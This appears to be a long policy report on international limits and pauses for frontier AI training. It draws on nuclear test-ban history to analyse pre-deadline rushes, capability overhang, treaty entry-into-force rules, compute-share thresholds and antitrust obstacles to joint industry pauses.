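AI companies are already competing to release better models, so a deadline might speed them up less than the example implies. They would need spare chips, money or staff to go faster.

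### Four nuclear deadlines

#### The halt of October 1958

The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, up from 32 the year before. The Soviet total rose from 16 to 34, while Britain's fell from seven to five. Much of the American increase was planned before anyone had set a date for a halt.

The largest American series, Hardtack, took place in the Pacific between April and August. In spring 1957 its planners wanted 31 explosions, according to the Department of Energy's *Battlefield of the Cold War*. President Eisenhower disliked preparing so many tests while offering to suspend them, so by November the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the weapons programme, had cut the list to 22. The prospect of a ban was at first reducing the number of tests. By late January the list had grown back to 25, partly because the navy wanted a warhead for its Polaris missile sooner.

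By June 1958 the laboratories and the armed forces feared that the Pacific series might be their last chance to test, and Eisenhower approved seven more explosions. The series ended with 35.

On 22 August Eisenhower announced a one-year halt from 31 October, which left ten weeks. The commission already had 14 tests planned in Nevada for the autumn. It kept requesting more tests and received its last approval on 29 October. By 30 October it had carried out 37 tests in 49 days, with four on each of the two busiest days. Another device hung from a balloon throughout 31 October, but the weather might have carried a damaging shock wave to nearby towns, and the commission cancelled the test at midnight.

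Official histories give the original plan as 14 tests but differ on the plan as it stood at the end of August. The Department of Energy puts it at 16 tests, while the Defense Nuclear Agency, a Pentagon body that later studied the troops' exposure to radiation, puts it at 32.

Subtracting those 14 from the 37 leaves 23 hurried tests in Nevada. Adding the seven approved in June for the Pacific makes 30, or about two-fifths of the American total for the year. The number of hurried tests rises to 36 or 37 when measured against the plans of January 1958, before most of the additions. Most of the hurried tests were small. Of the 37 in Nevada, 18 were safety experiments, mostly to check that an accident would not set off a warhead, and 11 of the other 19 yielded less than a kiloton.

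The Soviet Union also hurried to finish testing before the deadline but missed it, conducting tests on 1 and 3 November. The American histories do not establish how many of its tests were added because of the deadline.

The rush in Nevada released enough fallout to cause near panic in Los Angeles. It also gave American scientists enough data to keep them busy for at least a year or two, which made the halt easier to accept. Ten weeks was long enough because the commission already had the devices, the crews and a test site. AI developers with large data centres would be in a similar position.

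#### The treaty of 1963

In 1962 the United States carried out 96 tests and the Soviet Union 79. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* attributes the record American total partly to the prospect of a ban on open-air tests. But the Soviet Union had resumed testing in September 1961, and President Kennedy was under pressure to respond when he approved a new Pacific series in March 1962. The yearly totals don't show how much each motive contributed.

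The United States and the Soviet Union did not rush to test in the open air before the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which was signed in August 1963 and took effect in October. The Soviet Union carried out no tests that year. The United States carried out 47, but according to the Federation of American Scientists, every American test after early November 1962 took place underground, where the treaty would still allow testing.

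Both governments had just completed large series of atmospheric tests and could continue testing underground, so they had little reason to hurry. A training limit might cause less of a rush if developers could still do useful work below it. But they would have to see smaller runs as a good substitute for larger ones, which currently bring them large gains.

#### The 150-kiloton limit

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the 150-kiloton limit on 3 July 1974, but it did not apply until 31 March 1976. That gave almost 21 months' notice. The American total fell slightly over the period, while the Soviet total was a little higher than in 1973 but did not keep rising:

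| | 1973 | 1974 | 1975 | 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 24 | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| Soviet Union | 17 | 21 | 19 | 21 |

These Arms Control Association totals don't show how the size of the explosions changed. Fredsakademiet's *Operation Anvil 1975-1976*, a Danish list of American tests, includes three tests of between 200 kilotons and a megaton from late October 1975 to early January 1976. US government lists add at least four more above 200 kilotons in February and March, the last two weeks before the limit began. From 1969 to 1973, the United States carried out only seven tests above 150 kilotons, according to press figures that the Soviet negotiator Roland Timerbaev cites in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007).

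The laboratories may have planned some of these large tests anyway, but the deadline probably determined their timing. The rush was not larger partly because, as Timerbaev recalls, both countries had essentially finished developing their most powerful warheads. The Ford Library's *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* explains that they also needed time to negotiate a companion treaty on civilian explosions, without which the limit would have been incomplete.

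A training limit could have the same effect. Developers might do the same number of runs but make the last few much larger, and anyone who counted only the runs would miss the increase.

#### France and China before the CTBT

France's final series had five tests in 1995 and one in January 1996. France had conducted six tests a year before its pause, so this series fitted a normal year's programme into about five months. President Chirac wanted data for simulations and a final check on a new submarine warhead. France probably would have wanted those tests even without a treaty, but the approaching ban meant it could not put them off.

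China tested twice a year from 1994 to 1996, with no surge at the end. Its testing did speed up over a longer period, from two tests in 1985–1989 to nine in 1992–1996. But China had already tested twice in 1992 before the United States set a date for ending its own tests, and negotiations on the CTBT began only in 1994. A plan to modernise its warheads could explain the increase just as well as the prospect of a ban could.

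### Early evidence from AI

#### Chip stockpiling

Chinese companies have bought chips early when they expected new American export controls. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about $5 billion of chips from Nvidia, with $1 billion to arrive that year and the rest in 2024. The companies feared new restrictions, but they also needed chips for the chatbots that every large technology company was then building, so outsiders cannot tell how much they would have ordered anyway.

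The United States published stricter export controls on 17 October 2023 and planned for them to take effect after 30 days. Six days later it told Nvidia that the rules for its main AI chips applied immediately. Deliveries due in 2024 then needed a licence. In April 2025 the government restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, without a delay. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter but could not ship another $2.5 billion worth.

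These cases suggest that buyers stockpile before a limit on chips and that short notice reduces how many chips they receive. A limit on training might instead lead a company to buy fewer chips if it could use new ones only to serve customers. But a company that expected the limit to be short might buy more, so that it could start a huge run as soon as training became legal again.

#### The European transition rule

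The European Union's AI Act became law in August 2024, and its duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Developers of models on the European market by that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A company could therefore gain two years by releasing a model just before the 2025 deadline instead of just after it.

Two leading developers did not take that opportunity. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-5 two days later. Both models would have qualified for the longer transition if the companies had released them a week earlier.

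But the Act allowed both models. It required documentation, a copyright policy and, for the largest models, risk assessments. The European Commission could not impose fines for breaches until August 2026, and both companies had already signed a voluntary code based on the same duties. Their choice is evidence that developers do not rush to avoid rules they can easily follow, but it is weak evidence of how they would respond to a ban on a model worth billions of dollars.

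### How much difference the notice makes

The size of the largest training run on the day a limit starts depends on today's largest run, how fast runs are growing, and how much notice developers receive:

largest run at the start = largest run today × annual growth^(months of notice ÷ 12)

Suppose the largest training run today uses 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and that figure grows fivefold a year, about the rate Epoch AI has estimated since 2020. With twelve months' notice, the largest run will use 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the time the limit begins. With three months' notice, it will use about 7.5 × 10²⁶.

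A slightly different growth rate changes the results little. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite a 1.5-billion-fold increase in the computation used for leading models over fourteen years, or about 4.5-fold a year, which gives 2.3 × 10²⁷ and 7.3 × 10²⁶.

These figures describe ordinary growth, without any rush. Suppose a developer also triples the size of its last run by taking chips away from customers and other research:

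| Notice | Ordinary growth | With a tripled final run |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 12 months | 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

A rush with three months' notice would produce a training run almost as large as a year of ordinary growth would. At the chip speed assumed in earlier examples, the ordinary 90-day run needs about 240,000 chips and the tripled run about 720,000. Renting the extra 480,000 chips for 90 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $3.1 billion, so the price of rushing in the first example is realistic.

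Short notice still makes it harder to rush a training run before a limit begins. Even the fastest-built frontier data centre took about four months, so a developer with three months' notice would have to use chips already in place and start almost at once. It might not have time for the small experiments that normally come before a very large run. A developer with a year's notice could order more chips, finish the experiments and still have time for the run.

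### What happens when a pause ends

An overhang is the stock of chips, data and methods that builds up during a pause and allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ends. Developers might then skip several of the gradual steps that opponents of a pause want researchers to study.

Between 2006 and 2021, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every two and a half years. Training methods also improve, and the earlier estimate put the fall in the computation needed for a given result at about threefold a year. The possible jump after a three-year pause depends on which of these continues:

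| During the pause | Growth in the largest possible run | Gain from better methods | Combined effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies keep adding computing power at the current rate, and research continues | 125 times | 27 times | About 3,400 times |
| Companies keep the same budget for chips, and research continues | 2.3 times | 27 times | About 60 times |
| Companies add no chips, and research runs at half speed | None | 5 times | About 5 times |

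The first row is close to where developers would have been without a pause, but they would arrive there suddenly, with no experience of the models in between. The combined figures are rough because extra computing and better methods do not always substitute for each other.

#### Has this happened with other technologies?

The strongest reply is AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). The research group searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where something external interrupted a growing trend and progress then rapidly returned to that trend. It found no good example.

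The closest example of rapid catch-up after a pause was the land speed record. It stopped rising in 1939 because of the Second World War and barely improved until 1963, when drivers began to use jet engines developed for aircraft. The record then rose quickly for two years but never quite returned to its earlier trend. Commenters on *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* also discussed the US Navy between the world wars, but the pattern did not appear in other great powers' navies.

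AI Impacts suggests three reasons why such jumps are rare:

- Governments seldom lift a ban completely. American biologists stopped experiments with recombined DNA in 1974 and resumed most of them the following year, but under strict new guidelines.
- A ban drives investors and talented people into other fields, and the people may be slow to return.
- A ban reduces demand for whatever the technology uses, so those parts improve more slowly too.

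The last reason is weaker for AI if a limit covers only training, because companies would still want chips to serve customers. The temporary ban suggested by the AI Futures Project would require them to use all their computing to serve customers, so they would have a strong reason to keep buying chips. A chip that can serve customers can usually also train a model, so its owner could switch it to training when the ban ended.

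Nuclear testing is a better parallel than most of the technologies that AI Impacts examined. During the halt that began in 1958, the US Atomic Energy Commission dug tunnels and tried to stay ready to test within 90 days. In the first 60 days after the Soviet Union resumed testing, its open-air tests had a greater total yield than all previous test series by all countries, according to the Department of Energy.

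The Soviet Union carried out no tests in 1959 or 1960, then 59 in 1961 and 79 in 1962. Its average over those four years was 34.5 tests a year, almost the same as its 1958 total of 34. By number of tests, it had made up for the whole halt within about sixteen months of resuming. The comparison is imperfect because 1958 was an unusually busy year and the number of tests does not measure how much the weapons improved. But it is evidence that a pause can leave a backlog if the people and facilities remain ready.

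### Ways to reduce the rush and the jump

#### An immediate standstill

A government could announce a limit and apply it the same day, much as the United States did when it brought forward its chip controls in 2023. Developers would then have no time to start another large run.

The government would need to prepare legal powers and a clear definition of training in advance, without consulting the industry openly. It would also have to deal with runs already in progress. Stopping a 90-day run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the halfway point would interrupt about $520 million of computing at $3 per chip-hour. The developer could save the unfinished model but might never be allowed to complete it.

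Plans for an international standstill would be harder to keep secret, which could give developers time to rush through large training runs before it began. American laboratories added tests in June 1958, ten weeks before Eisenhower announced the halt. Governments could agree to freeze the largest training runs while they negotiated the full agreement. That would remove most of the time for a rush, but a country that liked the freeze could prolong the talks to keep it in place.

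#### A cap set at a past date

Another option is to let developers keep only the advantages they had on a date that has already passed. For example, a government could announce in June that any model trained above the limit after 1 January of that year must stay out of use once the limit begins. Developers could still rush to train models before the limit begins, but they would gain much less.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) set a cutoff date that had already passed when the treaty opened for signature in July 1968. It recognises as nuclear-weapon states only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no country could gain that status by testing during the final negotiations. India tested in 1974 and did not qualify. The cutoff removed a legal reward for testing, but countries could still want a bomb for its military value.

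A past cutoff date would also favour whoever was ahead then. China might refuse a date that preserved an American lead, and American developers might object that they had trained their models lawfully. Inspectors would need reliable records of when each training run took place, and they could not easily confirm that a company had deleted a forbidden model.

The European Commission's guidance on the AI Act generally treats later training by the same developer as part of the original model. A training limit that copied this approach could let a company keep improving a model it had started before the cut-off. To prevent this, the limit would have to count all computation after that date, including further training of old models.

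#### Limits on chips as well as runs

Limiting chips would reduce the jump at the end of a pause, because developers could not build much larger clusters while they waited. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest production caps, which would have this effect. The "hardwired pause" would go further by phasing out training chips.

Fewer chips would mean higher prices or slower service for everyone who uses AI, and chip makers would lose sales. Customers such as hospitals and universities would have to compete for a smaller supply even if they never trained a large model.

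A chip limit announced in advance would also encourage stockpiling like that seen in China. Governments could base each company's allowance on the chips it held at a past date, so that later purchases would not increase it. That would require a good register of existing chips, which governments do not yet have. Better training methods would still add to the overhang unless research slowed too.

#### Gradual release

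Governments could end a pause by raising the limit in stages. Suppose training is capped at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for three years while companies' computing power keeps growing at the current rate of fivefold a year. Companies could then train a model with 125 times as much computation as the cap allows. If the limit then rose tenfold a year and computing power kept growing at the same rate, the limit would take about seven years to catch up with what companies could do.

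Returning to the old limit could itself cause a jump in capability. After three years of research at the current rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would be as effective as one 27 times larger before the pause. To resume at the old level of capability, governments would have to set the limit at about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and companies would have to accept far less compute than they were allowed before the pause.

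Raising the limit gradually would also keep inspectors at work for years after the pause officially ended. Each increase would give companies and governments another chance to argue for a larger one. A complicated schedule would make these problems worse. In 1974 Soviet defence officials wanted separate quotas for explosions of different sizes: one or two above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. Timerbaev recalls that the Soviet side dropped the idea partly because it would have required stricter monitoring than Moscow would accept.

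## Who must join and when the agreement takes effect

An international limit on AI training could take effect once a few governments have accepted it, or only after dozens have. Nuclear test ban treaties have used both approaches. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, also called the Partial Test Ban Treaty, needed three ratifications and took effect 66 days after the three governments signed it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) needs 44 and still has not taken effect after thirty years.

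### How 44 countries got a veto

In 1996 several governments, including some of the nuclear powers, insisted that the CTBT should take effect only when eight particular countries had joined. These were the five recognised nuclear powers (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and India, Israel and Pakistan, which had stayed outside the NPT and probably had the means to build nuclear weapons. Other governments objected to a list of just those eight, because it looked arbitrary and seemed to reward countries for having nuclear weapons. The negotiators therefore wanted a neutral rule that would still cover all eight.

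The rule they agreed on covers every country that met three conditions, according to a US analysis of the treaty's annexes, *Annex 1 to the Treaty*:

- It belonged to the Conference on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, on 18 June 1996.
- It formally took part in the conference's 1996 session.
- It appeared on one of two IAEA lists of countries with nuclear power or research reactors.

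The date mattered because the conference had agreed only the day before to admit new members, including Israel. The second condition excluded Yugoslavia, which had broken up but still had a seat that nobody was allowed to use. Listing Yugoslavia might have implied that the government in Belgrade was the old country's only successor.

In *Sherlock Holmes Meets Rube Goldberg*, a law journal article on how to repair this rule, Koplow (2017) explains why some governments wanted every name on the list. None wanted to give up testing while a possible enemy remained free to test. The negotiators had also noticed that the Chemical Weapons Convention might soon reach its target of 65 ratifications without the United States or Russia, which had by far the largest stocks of these weapons. Both countries ratified it in 1997, so the looser rule did not keep them out.

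Some negotiators proposed softer rules for when the CTBT would take effect. The United States suggested that 95% of the 44 listed countries should be enough. Another proposal would have let each country waive the requirement for itself and be bound early. Britain, China, Russia, Egypt and Pakistan insisted on all 44, and the United States gave way because it feared losing the treaty. Most negotiators expected the requirement to delay the treaty by a few years at most.

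The 95% rule would not have brought the treaty into force. It would require 42 of the 44 ratifications, seven more than the treaty has now. A shorter list of required countries might not have helped either, because all nine missing countries except Egypt and Iran have nuclear weapons. Even if the list included only the five recognised nuclear powers, the treaty would still need ratification by the United States, Russia and China. It could be in force today only under a rule that did not require those three to ratify, and it would then leave out the countries with the largest arsenals.

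In early 1996, the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament research group, recorded that India wanted to link the treaty's entry into force to a timetable for nuclear disarmament. The final rule instead required India's ratification, which gave India one more reason to refuse the treaty. Johnson (2013), in *Embedding the CTBT in norms, law and practice*, reports that India saw the rule as "coercive". The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, so India could stop it from adopting the treaty. Australia and Belgium took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

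A veto can also encourage a country to wait for others. Chinese officials told Johnson in 2012 that China would ratify as soon as American ratification was certain. They had considered ratifying first to help the treaty's supporters in Washington, but decided that China would lose leverage, as they thought Russia had by ratifying in 2000. Indian officials wanted the United States and China to go first, and Pakistan was waiting for India. Johnson warned that Pakistan might demand access to civilian nuclear trade in return for ratifying. China could likewise use a veto over an AI agreement to seek an end to American restrictions on chip exports.

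The countries that have ratified cannot vote to change the rule. They hold regular conferences on how to speed up the remaining ratifications, but the conferences cannot waive any of the 44 required ratifications, according to *Article XIV*, another part of the US analysis.

### Starting without everyone

Only the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had to join the 1963 treaty for it to take effect. They signed it on 5 August, the US Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October. The negotiators knew that France and China were unlikely to join soon and decided not to wait for them.

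France and China have never joined the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France went on testing in the open air until 1974, and China until 1980. Johnson argues that the treaty restrained them anyway. France stopped after Australia and New Zealand took it to court, and China stopped under growing pressure from the treaty's members. But this took 11 years for France and 17 for China. An AI agreement that needed that long to influence outsiders would be of little use if they were only months behind its members.

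Koplow points out that the 1963 treaty would still not be in force if it had required ratification by the same 44 countries as the CTBT. Most arms control treaties gain members gradually. The NPT took effect in 1970, after the United States, the United Kingdom, the Soviet Union and 40 other countries had ratified it. Japan joined in 1976, China and France in 1992, and Brazil in 1998.

The Treaty of Tlatelolco, a 1967 ban on nuclear weapons in Latin America, nominally required every country in the region to ratify before it took effect. But any country could waive that condition for itself, which allowed the treaty to start early. Within eight years it applied to about three-quarters of the region's countries. Argentina, Brazil and Chile followed in 1994, and Cuba in 2002.

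Koplow would give the CTBT a similar waiver through a second treaty. Governments did something comparable in 1994, when they rewrote the Law of the Sea Convention's deep-sea mining rules before the convention took effect. Including a waiver in an AI agreement from the start would be easier. Britain and Japan, for example, could then accept binding limits and inspections while the United States and China were still negotiating. The largest training runs would continue elsewhere, but inspectors would gain experience using real legal powers.

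### What refusing to join has cost

President Clinton sent the CTBT to the Senate in 1997. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to deal first with two unrelated agreements, on missile defence and climate change, and the treaty stalled for almost two years. In July 1999 all 45 Democratic senators asked Helms for hearings, but he refused, according to the Arms Control Association. The Senate's leaders then scheduled a vote at less than two weeks' notice. On 13 October, 48 senators voted for the treaty and 51 against, short of the two-thirds majority it needed.

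The United States did not resume testing after the Senate rejected the treaty, but it lost the chance to demand inspections abroad, and China gained a reason to delay ratifying it. The treaty lost momentum, but India, Pakistan and North Korea could have kept it from taking effect even if the Senate had approved it.

India, Pakistan and North Korea, which never signed the treaty, are the only countries known to have tested since it opened for signature. This does not prove that signing prevented tests, because a government planning a test had good reason not to sign. Johnson gives somewhat better evidence. Weapons scientists and officials in several countries hinted to her that the treaty had helped them resist political pressure for more tests.

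After their tests in May 1998, India and Pakistan indicated that they would sign the test ban treaty by September 1999, according to an Arms Control Association list from that autumn. They missed that deadline before the US Senate rejected the treaty, so the rejection cannot explain why they missed it, though it did make it easier for them to keep refusing.

The major powers have not resumed nuclear testing, even though three non-signatories have carried out ten tests in thirty years. An AI agreement might not survive as many exceptions, because an outsider that trained a much stronger model could sell it worldwide or publish it, and developers inside the agreement would immediately face competition from it.

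### What a signature obliges a country to do

Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it must not do anything that would defeat the treaty's "object and purpose". The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention but generally accepts this rule as customary law, which binds countries whether or not they have joined a treaty.

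The duty is vague because a country can break a treaty's terms without defeating its purpose. The five recognised nuclear powers settled the main question for the CTBT in September 2016 by jointly declaring that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose. The UN Security Council endorsed their view a week later. It is less clear how long the duty lasts. For countries that have ratified, Article 18 applies only if entry into force is not "unduly delayed", and some lawyers think the long wait has weakened the duty for everyone.

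A signatory can end the duty by making clear that it does not intend to join. Clinton had signed the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, but in 2002 the George W. Bush administration publicly renounced it and informed the UN Secretary-General by letter. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, points out that Bush sent no such letter about the CTBT, although he opposed it. Bunn and Rhinelander (1999) argued in *Senate CTBT Rejection Not The End* that the Senate's rejection of the CTBT had not freed the United States from the norm against testing either. Russia withdrew only its ratification in 2023, so it still has a signatory's duty.

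Signing an AI agreement would create a similar duty, but violations would be harder to identify. A single nuclear explosion clearly violates a total test ban, whereas a single training run of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP might not defeat the purpose of a treaty with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. Stockpiling chips might undermine the treaty more. Negotiators could reduce disputes over violations by listing the acts signatories must avoid in the treaty.

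They would also have to deal with sudden exits. Article 18 does not require notice, so a government could send its letter and let its companies start training the same day. A notice period, such as the four months Finke suggests, would prevent this.

### Applying a treaty before it is in force

Article 25 of the Vienna Convention allows governments to apply all or part of a treaty provisionally, before it enters into force, if the treaty provides for this or the negotiating states agree to it in some other way. Unlike a signature, provisional application would give the treaty's rules legal effect among the countries that accept it.

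The CTBT does not mention provisional application, but Canadian and Dutch diplomats discussed it during the negotiations. Johnson describes how governments could still arrange it:

1. The countries that have ratified would hold a special conference, with the other signatories as observers.
2. They would agree on a protocol that put the treaty into effect among themselves. It could include every ratifying country automatically unless that country opted out.
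3. Signatories that had not ratified could opt in through a decision by their governments.
4. The UN General Assembly could endorse the result by majority vote.

Governments have applied treaties provisionally before, for instance the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe. Koplow regards the CTBT's monitoring network as provisional application in practice, although the signatories avoided the term when they set it up. Full provisional application would add inspections and dispute procedures, but only among participating states. Inspectors could visit Kazakhstan or France but would still have no right to enter the US test site in Nevada or China's at Lop Nur. Some experts also fear that hold-outs could use a provisional arrangement as an excuse to delay ratification indefinitely.

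Provisional application would be more useful for AI if governments wrote it into the agreement from the start. The United States and China could sign a training limit and apply it the next week, while the Senate and China's legislature considered ratification. Under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a country can normally end provisional application by telling the others that it will not join, but a treaty may set a different rule, such as a notice period. An American president who accepted such an arrangement without Congress would probably face a court challenge, especially if it restricted private companies.

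### How many actors an AI agreement would need

The number of parties that must join depends on what an agreement controls. The figures in the table are approximate because experts disagree about which developers are at the frontier and which data centres count as large.

| Group | Approximate number | Where they are |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Five American companies, and about as many Chinese ones some months behind | United States, China |
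| States that host AI data centres | 32 in a 2025 count by University of Oxford researchers; far fewer host very large ones | Mainly the United States and China, then Europe, the Gulf and other parts of Asia |
| Makers of advanced chips and their key suppliers | One dominant manufacturer, three memory makers and one maker of the most advanced printing machines, plus China's own industry | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, Netherlands, China |
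| Developers of strong open-weight models | At least half a dozen, about six to eight months behind the frontier | Mainly China, with some in the United States and Europe |

The five American companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run. Some developers belong to two groups. OpenAI, for example, sells access to its strongest models but has also released an open-weight one.

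Taiwan, where TSMC is based, would be particularly hard to include. Most governments do not recognise it as a state, and China would not accept a treaty that listed it as one. The IAEA already inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities under an arrangement that involves the United States. AI inspectors could use a similar arrangement.

#### Why a small number might help

The United States and China could restrain nearly all frontier developers through their own laws. Scher and colleagues expect that a coalition led by the two would attract most other countries, because it could offer them security and access to computing and impose economic sanctions on those that refused. Their expectation is plausible because many countries depend on American or Chinese chips. The coalition would have less leverage over a country that already had the chips it needed.

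Even an agreement between only two governments may be hard to reach. The CTBT's supporters have persuaded 179 countries to ratify it, but not the United States or China. An AI treaty that needed only those two would depend on governments that have been hard to persuade in the case of nuclear testing.

#### Companies are not states

A treaty still binds a government after its leaders change, but a company can merge, move its work abroad or lose its best researchers to a new competitor. New developers can appear quickly, as xAI did in 2023, so a fixed list of companies would soon be out of date. A law covering every large training run in a country would also apply to newcomers.

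One advantage of having companies as parties to a limit is that governments can punish them much more easily than other countries can punish the United States or China. Companies depend on governments for electricity connections, building permits and the enforcement of their contracts, and a government can fine them or cut off their power.

#### Entry gets cheaper

The number of possible developers will grow if the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues estimate that training OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips could complete a run that size in about 145 days, and many universities and medium-sized companies could afford to do this. Scher and colleagues also warn that the longer governments wait, the more likely AI hardware is to spread and chip production is to expand beyond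 a few firms.

The history of nuclear weapons shows that more actors can become able to use a technology without more of them using it. Carl Robichaud, who runs a grant programme on nuclear risks, made this argument in the magazine Asterisk in 2023. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine do, although about two dozen keep some ability to build them. Most governments decided they were better off without the bomb, and Robichaud attributes the small number of nuclear-armed countries to protection by allies, export controls, the threat of sanctions or force, and a growing norm against the weapons.

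Robichaud's explanation gives some hope for AI, but he acknowledges that AI, unlike the bomb, has widespread civilian uses and could bring enormous benefits. Governments might therefore have to offer far more in return for restraint than they offered countries that gave up the bomb.

#### Nobody can recall a released model

Thousands of people can copy a model's weights (its parameters) within hours after a developer publishes them, whereas North Korea's bomb test did not give other countries the design. No later treaty can get the weights back, and users can train the model further with much less computation than the original run needed.

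An agreement would have to cover open-weight developers before they reached a dangerous level of capability. If they are six to eight months behind the leading company, governments would have roughly that long to bring them in after that company reached the dangerous level. Slow ratification would therefore be risky. The United States took three years from signing the CTBT to voting it down.

A halt to frontier training might slow open-weight developers, because they would have less to copy, but any who stayed outside the agreement could eventually overtake those who joined.

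### A rule based on shares of computing power

An agreement could take effect once the countries that have ratified it hold a certain share of the world's AI computing power. This rule would give most weight to the countries where large training runs are possible, and no single small country could block the agreement.

Suppose the United States has 75% of the computing power, China 15% and all other countries together 10%. The table shows which combinations would satisfy three possible rules:

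| Who has ratified | Combined share | 55% rule | 86% rule | 91% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States alone | 75% | Met | Not met | Not met |
| United States and all others except China | 85% | Met | Not met | Not met |
| United States and China | 90% | Met | Met | Not met |
| China and all others except the United States | 25% | Not met | Not met | Not met |

The United States could meet a 55% rule alone, although the rule sounds like it requires a majority of the world, and no group of countries could meet it without the United States. Any rule above 85% gives the United States and China each a veto. A rule above 90% also requires at least some of the other countries to join.

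The most useful range is therefore between 85% and 90%, where the United States and China must both join but need nobody else. In general, if *c* is China's share and *o* is the combined share of all others, that range is

1 − *c* < threshold ≤ 1 − *o*.

A threshold can require both the United States and China to join, without requiring a third country, only if China has more computing power than all the remaining countries together. With China at 10% of the world's computing power and the remaining countries at 15%, no such threshold exists.

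#### What the available data show

The 75% and 15% figures match Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of where the world's AI supercomputers were. But that estimate covered only about 10% to 20% of global capacity, so the real shares could be quite different.

Epoch AI's newer count of frontier chips groups them by owner instead of location. It attributes 5.5% of them to China and 16.6% to smaller companies and unknown holders. If 5.5% were China's whole share, China could veto the agreement only if the rule required the owners of more than 94.5% of chips to join. China's share could be higher, since some of the other owners may also be Chinese. The count also does not adjust for chip speed.

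These data are not good enough to decide when a treaty takes effect. A sixth of the chips are not clearly traced, so nobody could confirm that a coalition had reached 86%. Governments would also have to decide whether an American company's data centre in the Gulf counts towards the United States or the host country. Each would prefer the answer that gave it more influence, and some might build or buy chips to increase their share.

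Shares would also change after the agreement began. Suppose the members started with 85% of the world's computing power and China, outside the agreement, had the rest. If the members then stopped adding chips while China doubled its capacity every year, their share would fall to 59% after two years and 41% after three. A treaty based on shares would therefore need a rule for such a decline, such as letting members suspend the limit if their combined share fell below half.

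A simpler rule would name the United States and China and add a modest number of other countries, as the NPT did with three governments and 40 others. For example, an AI agreement could require the United States, China and any five of the next ten countries by computing power. None of those ten would have a veto, and small errors in the computing data would rarely matter. The United States and China would each still have a veto, but a training limit without either of them would achieve little.

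### Can companies stop together?

Any developer may lawfully pause its own training, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026. A joint pause is legally riskier, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 makes such agreements a crime in serious cases. Companies can face fines of $100 million or more, and customers can sue for three times their losses. The European Union can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

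A good motive may not protect the companies from antitrust liability. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that barred its members from competing on price. The association argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to accept that competition itself was dangerous and said such arguments belonged in Congress.

A pause in training differs from a ban on price competition, and companies could argue that they were setting a safety standard. American courts often judge such standards by weighing their benefits against their harm to competition, and European law exempts some agreements that benefit consumers. But no court appears to have ruled on a joint pause in AI training, and a company's lawyers would probably advise against being the test case.

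Companies can still legally ask a government together to impose a limit, because American law protects their right to lobby jointly. They can also share some safety research and separately announce their own decisions. But a public offer to stop if competitors do the same could look like an invitation to make an illegal agreement. Demis Hassabis's statement that he would support a pause if others joined is legally safer if read as a call for government action than as an offer to rival companies.

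#### How a government could make a pause binding

A government could remove most of the legal risk by imposing the limit itself. It has at least three ways to do so:

- **A law.** Congress could ban training runs above a certain size. Companies would then be obeying the law instead of an agreement with competitors, and the limit would cover developers that had never volunteered.
- **An approved agreement.** The Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the US government to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against competition claims. The government used this power during the COVID-19 pandemic to coordinate medical supplies. Opponents could object that an act meant to support production was being used to stop it.
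- **Separate contracts.** Each developer could promise the government to stay below the limit, in return for public contracts or access to government-owned computing. The contract could set a penalty for breaking the promise. A company that wanted neither benefit could refuse.

A law would take the longest to put in place but would be the hardest for a company to escape. An approved agreement or a set of contracts could start sooner and last until Congress acted. Under either, a company that quit the moratorium would face legal consequences, but only companies that had agreed to it would be bound.

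National laws could also help the United States and China stop at the same time. Each could pass a law that took effect only when the other's did, on a set date and with inspectors already in place. The 1992 US law on nuclear testing also made American restraint depend on what other countries did.

Such laws would have to cover companies' work abroad, or an American developer could move a large training run to a data centre in another country. The CTBT requires each party to forbid its citizens from carrying out nuclear explosions anywhere in the world. An AI law could apply the same principle to companies based in the country and to the foreign subsidiaries they control.
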